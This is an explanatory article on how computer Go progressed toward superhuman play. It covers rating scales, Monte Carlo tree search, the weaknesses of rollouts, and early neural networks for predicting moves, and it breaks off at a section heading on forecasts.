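# Computer Go's rise from strong amateur to superhuman play, 2015–2017

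## How is strength at Go measured?

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that play Go, a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. For decades it lagged far behind computer chess. In early 2015, almost eighteen years after the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, the best Go programs still played only like strong amateurs. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, then beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a stronger version that had learned without any human games. The size of this rise depends on how strength is measured. Players and programmers use two scales that do not match perfectly.

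### The game

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 points. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones captures the group and removes it from the board. Each side tries to end up with more of the board than the other. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the number of empty points those stones surround.

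Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensating points called komi. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* and played all their test games under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. The half point rules out a draw.

### Ranks and handicap stones

Go players use kyu and dan ranks. KGS, an online Go server whose ranks were the usual measure of programs' strength before AlphaGo, follows the Japanese convention. According to its *Rating System*, beginners start at 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve, then up from 1 dan to 9 dan, the level of the strongest amateurs. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's professional Go association, lists amateur ranks from 25 kyu to 8 dan in *Dan and Kyu ranks*. Nobody calibrates these scales against each other, so a player's rank can differ by several steps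 between countries or servers.

Professionals have a separate ladder, also numbered from 1 to 9 dan. An amateur 5 dan is commonly written "5d" and a professional 5 dan "5p". The difference is large, since by convention a newly accepted professional is about as strong as an amateur 7 dan. Professional organisations award these ranks, and KGS displays them but does not compute them. Professional ranks are much closer together in strength than amateur ranks.

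A difference of one amateur rank generally calls for a handicap of one stone. The weaker player takes Black and starts with the handicap stones on the board, which are in effect free moves. KGS gives the example of a 2 dan against a 3 kyu, who are four ranks apart and should have a good game at four stones. Professional ranks are closer together, and as a rule of thumb the whole range from 1p to 9p spans two or three stones at most. The handicap that makes a game even therefore measures the gap in strength between two players, whether they are two people or a person and a program.

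In an ordinary handicap game White gets no komi, and Silver and colleagues estimate that K handicap stones are then worth K − ½ free moves. In their own handicap games they kept the komi at 7.5, because they had trained AlphaGo's value network (the neural network that estimates who will win from a position) only for that komi, so K stones were worth K − 1 free moves. A four-stone handicap in DeepMind's games was therefore worth three free moves, half a move less than a club player would assume.

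KGS works out its ranks from results. KGS's *Rating System Math* sets the probability that A beats B in an even game at

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(Rank B − Rank A)))

where k is a number that governs how much one rank is worth. For each handicap stone the server subtracts one from White's rank. It then looks for the rank that makes the player's actual wins and losses most probable, using games from the last 180 days and giving less weight to old games and to opponents whose own rank is doubtful. Since everybody's rank depends on everybody else's, the calculation never finishes, and the server simply keeps repeating it. Certain players of steady strength anchor the whole system. When the administrators change that group, as KGS explains to puzzled users, ranks shift a little even for people who have not played.

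### The Elo scale

Programmers mostly prefer Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the probability that the higher-rated player wins is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a rating gap d of 230 points, d/400 is 0.575 and 10 to the power −0.575 is about 0.27, so the higher-rated player's probability of winning is 1/1.27, or 79%. Equal ratings give 50%, a gap of 100 points gives 64%, 400 gives 91% and 800 gives 99%. Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. A 230-point favourite has odds of about 3.8 to 1, so a player rated 230 points above that favourite has odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of winning, against the lowest-rated of the three.

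Silver and colleagues equated the 230-point gap with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. (Their methods section prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would make 230 points worth only 64%. The 79% that they report fits the version with 10.)

The AlphaGo team ran a tournament among several Go programs and variants of AlphaGo, then used BayesElo to estimate all the ratings together from the full set of games. Frozen programs are convenient to rate this way because their strength does not change. Human players improve and decline, and *Whole-History Rating* (Coulom, 2008) gives a method for estimating ratings that change over time, tested on games from the Go server KGS.

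The model behind Elo ratings is crude. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in *Chance*, notes that the model uses a single curve for all players, though strong players may well perform more consistently than weak ones. It also notes that a model with only wins and losses suits chess badly because chess has so many draws. Go with a half-point komi avoids this problem. The article still finds the approximations fairly reasonable for chess.

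### Where Elo numbers mislead

Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so someone has to set the scale by fixing a reference player's rating, and the choice of reference and opponents matters. Silver and colleagues used Fan Hui, whose rating on a public list of professionals was 2,908. Nearly all the other games in their calculation were between programs, and only ten games against Fan Hui connected the scale to human players. A rating of 2,900 on that scale is only as trustworthy as those ten games.

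A program that searches ahead plays better with more time or more processors, so its rating depends on its hardware and time limit as well as its software. In DeepMind's tournament, each program had about five seconds a move. In Fan Hui's formal games, each side had an hour plus three extra periods of thirty seconds. DeepMind included those games in the same rating calculation without adjusting for the difference in thinking time.

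Lopsided results also make the estimate less reliable. If a program wins 99 games out of 100 against a rival, the formula puts it 798 points ahead, but if it wins 98, the lead is only 676. One game changes the estimate by more than 120 points, or about half an amateur dan. A 100% score gives no finite estimate. Giving the weaker side handicap stones moves the results closer to 50%, where each game gives more information about the difference in strength. DeepMind did this with three of the older programs.

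It would be convenient if one could then translate freely between stones and points, but the exchange rate varies with strength. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, collected the estimates he could find or derive:

| Basis of the estimate | Players | Elo points per stone |
|---|---|---|
| KGS's rating formula | 30 to 5 kyu | 148 |
| KGS's rating formula | 2 dan and above | 226 |
| DeepMind's four-stone games | KGS 2 to 6 dan | 153 |
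| DeepMind's four-stone games | KGS 6 to 10 dan | about 187 |
| Effect of komi on results | professionals | about 302 |

The rows from DeepMind's games show how Labelle estimated the rating value of a handicap stone. The program Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 in even games and performed like a player rated 2,526 when it received four stones. Four stones amount to three free moves, so dividing the gain of 597 by three gives 199 points a stone. The same calculation for a rival program, Zen, gives 175, and the average is 187. The professional figure is much less certain. Labelle started from the observation that one point of komi shifts the result by 3.1 percentage points, then extrapolated to a whole stone by assuming that a stone is worth 14 points of komi, a step he himself calls bold.

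Still, the direction is plausible, because stronger players waste less of an advantage, so a free move decides more games between them. A lead of 1,000 Elo points is worth more than five stones at 187 points per stone, a little over four at DeepMind's 230, and just over three at 302. Any estimate of how many years of earlier progress AlphaGo represented therefore depends on the rate used.

For 2015 to 2017, the most important pitfall in measuring strength is testing programs against their own earlier versions. Developers rely heavily on these tests because they are the easiest way to check an improvement. But two versions of a program share most of their design, so they misjudge most of the same positions. If the new version reads the same lines of play slightly further, it will exploit the old version's mistakes game after game. Human opponents make different mistakes and punish different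 ones. A version that beats its predecessor 79% of the time gains 230 points in a pool of two, but it may win well under 79% of its games against a person who used to break even with the predecessor. Only games against people can show how large the shortfall is.

### What counts as superhuman

A program is superhuman at Go if it can win clearly more than half of its even games against the best human players. An even game is played on the full board with normal komi and no handicap stones. An early version of this idea appears in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994), a doctoral thesis on which games computers would master. Allis used the category "over champion" for programs significantly stronger than the human world champion. The category below it, "world champion", was for programs with a rating close to the champion's or a close result against the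 champion over many games.

Getting enough games to measure strength reliably is difficult. If two players are exactly equal, a given one has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, but less than a 3% chance of winning at least 60 out of 100. Top professionals do not play a hundred serious games against a machine, so the case for calling a program superhuman usually has to combine a few formal games with a larger number of casual ones and with ratings, each of which has the weaknesses described above.

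By this definition, a superhuman program need not be anywhere near perfect play. Labelle quotes a common estimate that put perfect play about three ranks above the top professionals. The program also need not judge every position better than a person would, because the definition only concerns who wins whole games.

### Why Go was harder than chess

The usual explanation for why Go is hard for computers is the number of possible games. Allis estimated that a chess player has on average 35 legal moves to choose from and that a game lasts 80 moves, counting each side's moves separately. For Go, he estimated 250 and 150. These figures give about 10^123 possible lines of play in chess and 10^360 in Go. The estimates are rough, and the survey *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) used 10^400 for Go. By either estimate, no computer could ever search all the possible lines of play in Go.

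No computer could search the whole tree of chess or Go, but chess programs beat people anyway. They look some moves ahead and apply a quick formula to the position they have reached. This is harder in Go because, with 250 options per move, the same amount of searching doesn't look nearly as far ahead. But size does not seem to be the main obstacle, as Bouzy and Cazenave argued by comparing games. Go on a 9 by 9 board has about 10^85 lines of play, far fewer than chess, yet programs were still much weaker than people at it. Go-moku, a five-in-a-row game played on a 15 by 15 board, has vastly more possible positions than chess, yet Allis had solved it. Bouzy and Cazenave rejected the explanation that few people had bothered with small-board Go, and thought the difficulty lay in evaluating a position.

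In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead, and a player who has lost a queen for nothing is almost certainly losing. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive and how much of the board it will help to surround. Both depend on future moves. Müller recalls in *Counting the Score* that many early Go programs chose their moves without computing a score for the full board.

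Allis noted that people cope with 250 moves by considering only a handful, which they pick out through long familiarity with patterns of stones, and that they judge the strength of groups in the same way. He concluded that programs would have to acquire similar knowledge or compensate through search or some other means.

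## How did Go programs choose moves before AlphaGo, and why were they still amateurs in 2015?

### Hand-coded programs

Until the mid-2000s, most programmers tried to solve Go's evaluation problem by writing down what good players know. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) list the usual parts of such a program in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*. The program matched the board against several thousand hand-made patterns of stones. An influence function spread outwards from every stone and assigned a likely owner to each empty point. Separate modules worked out whether one side could capture a given block of stones or whether a group would survive. The program combined these judgements in a search of the whole board that looked only a few moves ahead and considered only a few candidates, and chose its move from the result.

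Hand-coded programs improved slowly. Each year the winner of the Ing Cup, a tournament for programs, played handicap games against three young people, often of student-professional strength. The program Goliath first won with 17 handicap stones in 1991, and Handtalk won with 11 in 1997. When the Ing Cup ended in 2000, no program had won with nine, the largest handicap in regular use. GNU Go, the first strong program with open source code, was also hand-coded and stayed competitive until about 2008. The best hand-coded programs were about 6 kyu on KGS, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey of the methods that replaced them.

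Faster computers hardly helped the hand-coded Go programs. A chess program usually plays better when it looks further ahead, but these programs had no quick, reasonable way to evaluate a position, so a deeper search mostly led to more positions that they misjudged. To improve their play, programmers had to write and test better rules by hand.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Rollouts let a program judge a position without an evaluation formula. The program plays both sides quickly and more or less at random from that position to the end of the game, where counting the score is easy. The share of wins over many rollouts is an estimate of who is ahead. In 1993, Bernd Brügmann used this idea in a program called Gobble, which estimated each move's value from the share of wins in many random games that included it. Gobble was much weaker than the hand-coded programs, and for years few people took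 the idea further.

Plain rollouts misjudge moves because random opponents answer badly. Suppose a move threatens a large group and the opponent has one good reply among 200. In random games the opponent nearly always misses it, so the threat looks excellent, and playing ten times as many random games doesn't correct the error. The program has to find the good reply and then assume that the opponent will play it.

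The French researcher Rémi Coulom published a way of doing this in 2006. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, merged rollouts and tree search into a single procedure, which he used in his program Crazy Stone. In the form that became standard, the program keeps a tree of positions in memory, with the current position at the root. For each position it stores how many simulated games have passed through it and how many of them each side won. It then repeats four steps for as long as its time allows:

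1. **Selection.** The program walks down the tree from the current position, choosing a move at each step by a formula, until it comes to a move that it has not yet tried.
2. **Expansion.** It plays that move and adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Rollout.** It plays a fast simulated game from there to the end.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the counts of every position that it passed on the way down.

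When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has simulated most often. The tree grows unevenly because the program simulates good moves more often than bad ones. In the example above, the one good reply gradually comes to appear in most of the simulated games, and the win rate of the threatening move falls to where it should be.

The formula in the selection step has to strike a balance. A program that always followed the best win rate so far could drop the best move for good after a few unlucky rollouts, and one that spread its simulations evenly would waste most of them. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, also published in 2006, took their answer from a gambling puzzle, the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one without losing too much on the others. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence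 bounds applied to trees), treats every position in the tree as a puzzle of this kind. It follows the move with the highest

score = w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that continued with this move, w is how many of those n the player to move won, and c is a constant. The first term is the win rate, and the second is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried.

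Suppose that c is 1, and that 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves:

| Move | Simulations (n) | Wins (w) | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Y | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Z | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program follows Z even though it has the worst record, because ten games are weak evidence. If Z then loses four times in a row, its score drops to 0.86 and the next simulation goes to Y. With c at 0.3, the program would have followed X instead of Z, since X would have scored 0.68, Y 0.62 and Z 0.60.

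Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, as the number of simulations grows, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root shrinks to zero. The proof works back from the end of the game. The rule finds the best move where the results are fixed, so the win rates one move earlier settle down, and this repeats back to the root. They tested UCT on artificial game trees and a sailing problem, not on Go. In the artificial trees, the number of simulations UCT needed to find the correct move grew roughly as the square root of the number of lines of play. If Go behaved the same way, finding the correct move among Allis's 10^360 lines would take about 10^180 simulations. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a program with a minute to think, whose play depends on the quality of its rollouts.

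Coulom had used a different selection formula and had focused more on backup. Averaging all the results at a position underestimates its value, because the average includes bad moves the program was only trying out. Taking the best move's value overestimates it, because the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high by chance. Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself on the 9 by 9 board, comparing each estimate with the program's estimate after twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the typical error was 6.4 points of score for the average and 41.7 for the maximum. After 262,144 simulations, the errors were 1.9 and 1.5. A mixture of the two did better than either at nearly every stage.

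On the 9 by 9 board, Crazy Stone won a KGS tournament for programs ahead of GNU Go, a result Coulom put down largely to luck. Its win rate in 100-game matches against GNU Go rose from 25% with four minutes a game to 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. It lost mostly through long tactical sequences that GNU Go read easily, and won through better judgement of the whole board. Searching the whole board this way did not seem reasonable to Coulom at 19 by 19.

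### What made the method strong

Programmers soon got Monte Carlo tree search to work on the full board, but they had to extend the basic method. A position has about 250 legal moves, so trying each one once takes 250 simulations. Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, who wrote the program MoGo in France, dealt with this by using RAVE (rapid action value estimation), which credits a move with the result of every simulation in which the same player made it at that point or later. A player occupies almost half the board during a simulation, so one simulated game gives information about well over a hundred moves instead of one.

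The shared statistics are quick but unreliable, so the program relies on them less as direct evidence builds up. In one common version, the direct win rate gets the weight √(n/(n + 3k)), where n is the number of direct simulations of the move and k is a constant, and the shared win rate gets the rest. With k at 1,000, the direct win rate gets a weight of 6% after ten simulations and 50% after 1,000. Sharing sometimes does harm. Couëtoux and colleagues show a position in which Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, missed the only winning move because the same move is terrible a little later. On average, though, the gain was large. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* reports that MoGo, once it used RAVE, played best with c at zero, so the program dropped the exploration bonus that the UCT proof depends on.

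Programs also began using patterns again, but now learned many of them from game records. For each candidate move, MoGo found the largest surrounding pattern that was still common in a database of expert games and calculated how often the experts had played there. It then added the move to the search tree with a record of imaginary wins and losses based on that frequency, which the results of real simulations gradually outweighed. The search therefore favored typical expert moves at first but could still choose an unusual one.

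Rollouts needed Go knowledge too, and this was harder to supply. A rollout has to take about a microsecond a move, which leaves time only for small patterns and rules such as capturing when possible. Gelly and David Silver (later the lead author of the AlphaGo paper) found that making the rollouts play better did not always make the program stronger. It matters more that the two sides' mistakes cancel out, so that the side that is ahead still wins most of the rollouts. Nobody had a good theory of how to achieve this. Hideki Kato, co-developer of the Japanese program Zen, told the German software company codecentric (2015) that improvement was a matter of trial and error, with a few thousand games for each test. Seven years after Coulom's paper, Fernando and Müller (2013) still wrote in *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go* that little was known about how simulations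 work in detail.

### The record against people

In 2009 the first of the new programs held low dan ranks for full-board play on KGS. Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, playing at 15 seconds a move on 26 processor cores. Crazy Stone reached 5 dan in 2012 and 6 dan by 2014. The open-source programs were somewhat weaker, though Fuego won the UEC Cup, the largest tournament for programs, in 2010, and Pachi won a KGS tournament for programs in May 2012. Baudiš introduced Pachi in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, and Silver and colleagues give its KGS rank as 2 dan.

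Games against professionals show the same climb. Couëtoux and colleagues collected the programs' most important wins on the full board, and these are some of them:

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan (8p) | 9 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba (4p) | 7 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba (4p) | 5 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi (6p) | 5 |
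| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya (9p) | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida (9p) | 4 |

The list leaves out losses, so a program that won one game in three looks the same as one that won all three. It also gives five stones for Zen's win in 2010, while *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives six. The handicaps therefore make the programs look slightly stronger than they were. Even so, the smallest handicap in the list fell from nine stones to four in under four years and then stayed there. Each spring from 2013, professionals gave four stones to the best programs of the UEC Cup. Crazy Stone won in both 2013 and 2014, and Zen lost in both, according to codecentric's *Man vs. Machine*. Couëtoux and colleagues put the gap to a top professional at about four stones.

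Programs had come much closer to professional strength on the 9 by 9 board. In August 2009, MoGo won an even game against Fan Hui, who later lost to AlphaGo on the full board, and Fuego beat the 9 dan professional Chun-Hsun Chou. But Zen lost six games in a row to three Japanese professionals in November 2012.

In October 2014 Crazy Stone played a match on the full board without a handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan who had been German champion eleven times. Codecentric sponsored it, and no player of his strength had ever agreed to a serious even match with a program. The first to win three games would win the match, and each player had an hour per game, followed by 40-second periods. Coulom told codecentric (2014) beforehand that he expected to lose every game. Crazy Stone won the first by 1.5 points, although it was running on Coulom's six-core desktop instead of the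 20-core machine he had planned to use. Dickhut won the next three.

A score of 3–1 is weak evidence, since a player has a 31% chance of beating an equal opponent 3–0 or 3–1. The explanations that the two men gave codecentric (2014) afterwards are more informative. Dickhut blamed his one loss on careless play and on letting Crazy Stone build up a large, loose area of the kind that suits such programs. After that he played more cautiously. He also noticed that a program that falls slightly behind immediately tries to force its way back into the lead, whereas an experienced player would keep the position unclear and wait for a mistake. Coulom found no obvious error in the close third game, but said that in the second and fourth the rollouts had been badly wrong about which groups would live.

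### Why rollouts misjudged fights

A group of stones is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of Go consists of working out whether a group can still make two eyes, which players call life and death. Even a modest player can often see that a group is safe because its owner has a good answer to every attack. In a rollout, the owner often fails to play that answer, and the group dies.

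*Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) starts from a 9 by 9 game played in Barcelona in 2010, in which the program Fuego had Black. White had two groups that were safe with reasonable play. To a professional, the game was over at move 12, but Fuego kept estimating its chances of winning at close to 50% for the next thirty moves.

Their explanation is that the probabilities multiply. If a rollout gets each of two independent fights right 60% of the time, it gets both right only 36% of the time (0.60 × 0.60). White needs both groups to survive, so the rollouts make a position that White has already won look like a probable win for Black. The program can usually work out a single fight within the search tree, but when there are two, the sequences of moves interleave and the tree becomes too deep, so it has to rely on the rollouts.

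They built 15 positions with two such groups, all of them lost for Black, who was to move. For each position, they also made two easier versions, adding stones to make one of the groups completely secure so that only one fight remained. Programs then searched each position with between 1,000 and 128,000 simulations. A correct estimate of Black's chances would be close to zero, but the most lenient test accepted any estimate of 50% or less. Of the seven programs that could report their estimates, most still failed this test in more than half of the 15 positions. Fuego's estimate never fell below 30% in any of them, even with 128,000 simulations. Most programs did much better on the easier versions. Zen did by far the best and solved most of the 15 harder positions as well. Its developers had described its rollouts as slow and full of Go knowledge.

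Another test used 33 positions containing a seki, a standoff in which two groups share their last empty points and whichever player moves there first loses their own stones. At their best, Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33, The Many Faces of Go solved 32 and Crazy Stone solved 30. Fuego, whose rollouts contained no rule about seki, failed about half. Extra simulations made little difference except for Aya, which improved from 27 to 32. GNU Go, the old hand-coded program, solved 29.

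The positions with two groups were chosen so that Fuego's search could settle one fight but not two, so Fuego's score overstates how often this problem arises in ordinary games. Programs of similar strength also behaved very differently on the tests, so no single weakness decided how strong a program was. Still, the tests could separate the effects of knowledge in the rollouts and the amount of search, which ordinary games mix together. Adding knowledge to the rollouts fixed the problem, while more search mostly did not. The problem could only have been worse on the full board, because programs can search much deeper on the 9 by 9 boards used in the tests.

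Capturing races were a harder case. In a capturing race, two groups that each lack two eyes surround each other, and whoever first fills all the empty points next to the enemy group (its liberties) captures it. A person can count the liberties to see who is ahead. If White has to fill eight liberties, the order hardly matters, but the tree search treated the 40,320 possible orders as different lines of play. Couëtoux and colleagues wrote that no program could reliably tell a race that needed an immediate move from one that was already decided. Learned patterns did not help, since filling a liberty is usually an ugly move that strong players make only to win a race.

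Programs also wasted the forcing moves that players save for a ko. In a ko, the players fight over a single stone, and the rules do not let a player retake at once. The player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Most programs played these threats too early, partly because the backup step averages in games where the opponent ignored the threat, which makes the move look better than it is.

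### Returns to more simulations

More simulations did make the programs stronger, but each doubling was worth less than the one before. Couëtoux and colleagues give results for MoGo against a copy of itself with half as many simulations. The Elo gains here come from applying the standard formula to their win rates:

| Simulations per move | Win rate, 9 by 9 | Elo gain | Win rate, 19 by 19 | Elo gain |
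|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the first doubling was worth well over one amateur rank and the last about a third of one. The games were between versions of the same program, so they probably exaggerate the gain against other opponents. Crazy Stone's results against GNU Go in 2006 also suggest that each doubling helps less than the one before. Doubling its time from four minutes to eight gained about 60 Elo points and doubling it again gained about 30, although 100 games per match leave a wide margin of error.

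A gap of four amateur ranks, at 187 Elo points each, comes to about 750 points. At 60 points per doubling of computation, closing it would have taken twelve or thirteen doublings, or roughly 6,000 times as much computation. This estimate assumes that the returns stop falling and that gains in self-play carry over to games against people, so the true figure would be higher, if more computation could close the gap at all. Doubling the processors also helped less than doubling the simulations, because Monte Carlo tree search uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, and processors working in parallel have to start new simulations before the earlier ones have finished.

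Coulom told codecentric that the group Crazy Stone misjudged in its fourth game against Dickhut would have lost it the game "even with 1000 times more CPU power". He thought the best programs had made no progress for almost two years. He could add more patterns to the rollouts, but games would always produce shapes that the rollouts got wrong. He thought rollouts needed to adapt to the current position, but no known way of doing that worked well enough.

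Kato strongly agreed a year later that progress had stalled. He wanted to combine Monte Carlo search with a separate program for solving life-and-death problems, which many had tried to do without success. Zen was about to play Dickhut using four computers with 64 cores in total. Kato rated it a mid-level 5 dan at that time limit, about 200 Elo points weaker than Dickhut, and gave it at most a 25% chance of winning. Dickhut won the match, which began on 3 October 2015, by 3–1 (codecentric, 2016).

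## How close to professional strength did the field seem in 2014 and 2015?

By the time Zen lost to Dickhut in October 2015, several groups had trained neural networks on game records to predict strong players' next moves, which supplied Go knowledge without anyone writing it by hand. Most forecasts of the period came too early to take these networks into account and were based instead on extrapolating the progress of older programs.

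### Move prediction as a learning task

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. To train one to predict moves, researchers give it positions from recorded games without the move the player chose. The network receives the board as a stack of 19 by 19 grids (one marks the player's own stones, another the opponent's, and so on) and gives each of the 361 points a probability. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual move, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Training adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on a batch of positions, then repeats this with other batches many thousands of times. Accuracy is the share of positions, from games outside the training set, in which the network's most probable move is the one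 the player made.

The networks used a convolutional design, which had recently transformed image recognition. Each layer applies the same small filters across the whole board, so a filter that has learned a shape in one corner can detect it anywhere. A 5 by 5 filter covers only a small area, but each further layer of 3 by 3 filters extends that area by one point on every side, so a deep network can relate stones that are far apart.

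Programmers had tried move prediction before, mostly with hand-chosen features, and had reached about 41% accuracy on games between strong amateurs. The resulting programs played badly on their own. Other players estimated one of them at 10 to 15 kyu, and GNU Go beat two others.

### The networks of December 2014

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) of the University of Edinburgh trained an eight-layer network to predict players' moves. They used two datasets of about 16.5 million positions each, one from 81,000 professional games and the other from 86,000 games between high-ranked players on KGS, an online Go server. Training took about four days on a single graphics processor (GPU). The network predicted 41.1% of the professionals' moves and 44.4% of the KGS players' moves.

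Clark and Storkey tested their neural network's strength by having it play its most probable legal move every time, without looking ahead. It won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go, and 12% to 14% against Fuego, which had ten seconds a move on two processor threads. They estimated its level at 4 to 5 kyu.

Maddison, Huang and colleagues published similar work in the same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), using far more computing power. The team, from the University of Toronto, Google Brain and DeepMind, included David Silver and Ilya Sutskever. Aja Huang was an amateur 6 dan and had studied the failures of rollouts with Müller. The team collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games and trained networks of several sizes on 50 GPUs. The largest had 12 layers and 2.3 million weights.

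| Layers | Filters per layer | Accuracy | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Huang tried the same task on a random sample of the test positions and guessed 52% of the moves, plus or minus 5.8 points. So the network predicted moves at least roughly as well as a 6 dan, but it played far below that level. Without search it won 47% of its games against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts a move, but only 11% when Pachi had 100,000. When a strong player's guess differs from the recorded move, it is usually another reasonable move, while a network's wrong guesses can include blunders that lose a large group. Maddison and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether a large group would live.

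Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to strength because a network can raise it just by learning that players tend to answer near the last move. Clark and Storkey deliberately kept previous moves out of the Edinburgh network's input for this reason. With 44.4% accuracy, it won about as often against GNU Go as the six-layer network in the table did with 51.2%. Maddison and colleagues included recent moves and left open whether this hurt their network's play.

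They also made a first attempt at combining a network with Monte Carlo tree search. Their network could evaluate only about 850 positions a second (0.15 seconds for a batch of 128), while the search ran about 47,000 rollouts a second. So they let the search continue without waiting for the network, and added the network's probabilities to the tree as they arrived. With 100,000 rollouts a move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games. The network could also greatly reduce the searching needed, since the player's actual move was among its ten most probable moves in 94% of positions.

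### Darkforest and the new Zen

Facebook's program, darkforest, followed in 2015. Yuandong Tian of Facebook and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University began it that May, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a network of 12 layers, most with 384 filters. After training on 144,748 KGS games, it predicted 57.1% of moves, about the same as AlphaGo's network. Tian and Zhu trained it on four GPUs in one machine, and a network typically played well after about two weeks.

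Their main change was to have the network predict the next three moves instead of one, so that each position taught it more about where the game was heading. This barely raised its accuracy on the first move, but it added 10 to 15 percentage points to its win rate against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts. They built three versions. The first, darkforest, predicts one move. The second, darkfores1, predicts three and learned from 75,172 professional games, and darkfores2 is the same network after further tuning. None of the programs in this table searched:

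| Network | Against Pachi, 10,000 rollouts | Against Pachi, 100,000 rollouts | Against Fuego, 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | 47.4% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| darkforest | 71.5% | 27.3% | 56.7% |
| darkfores1 | 88.7% | 59.0% | 78.0% |
| darkfores2 | 94.3% | 72.6% | 89.7% |

By the Elo formula, an increase in win rate from 11.0% to 72.6% against the same opponent is a gain of about 530 points, although the networks' accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. The true gain is uncertain because the two teams used different releases of Pachi.

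The networks also played people on KGS, which is better evidence of strength than games between programs. The first version held a rank between 1 kyu and 1 dan, darkfores1 was a strong 2 dan, and darkfores2 was a stable 3 dan, six or seven ranks above the estimate for the Edinburgh network a year earlier. They lost games by failing to make two eyes or by letting a large group die in a capturing race. Occasionally they lost a ladder, a chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group until it runs into the edge of the board. Strong players see in advance how a ladder will end, so the game records contained too few ladders for the network to learn the pattern. Tian and Zhu added a small search for ladders.

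Their strongest program, darkfmcts3, combined darkfores2 with Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike the DeepMind team, they made the search wait for the network. The search considered only the network's three most probable moves for the first 140 moves of a game, and five after that. With 75,000 rollouts a move on 44 GPUs, darkfmcts3 held a stable 5 dan on KGS. The short list of candidates was also a weakness, because the search never considered a move outside it, even if that was the only move that could save a group.

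A version of Tian and Zhu's program with 64 GPUs entered the KGS tournament for programs on 10 January 2016. It came third, behind Zen and the Korean program DolBaram (*Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, 2016). It lost to both of them on time and won its other five games. Tian and Zhu blame the loss to Zen on a bug in a game their program was winning, and say it would otherwise have come first.

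Zen's developers were adding neural networks at about the same time. An experimental version, Zen19X, briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because of the networks (Brundage, 2016, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*). That is about the strength of a new professional, but a rank held briefly is weak evidence, and the handicaps against professionals had hardly changed. Darkfmcts3 won one game and lost one against a Korean 6p who gave it four stones. On 7 February 2016, Zen still took four stones against Atsushi Ida, a Japanese 8p, on the same kind of server as Zen19X (post in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*).

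### What people forecast

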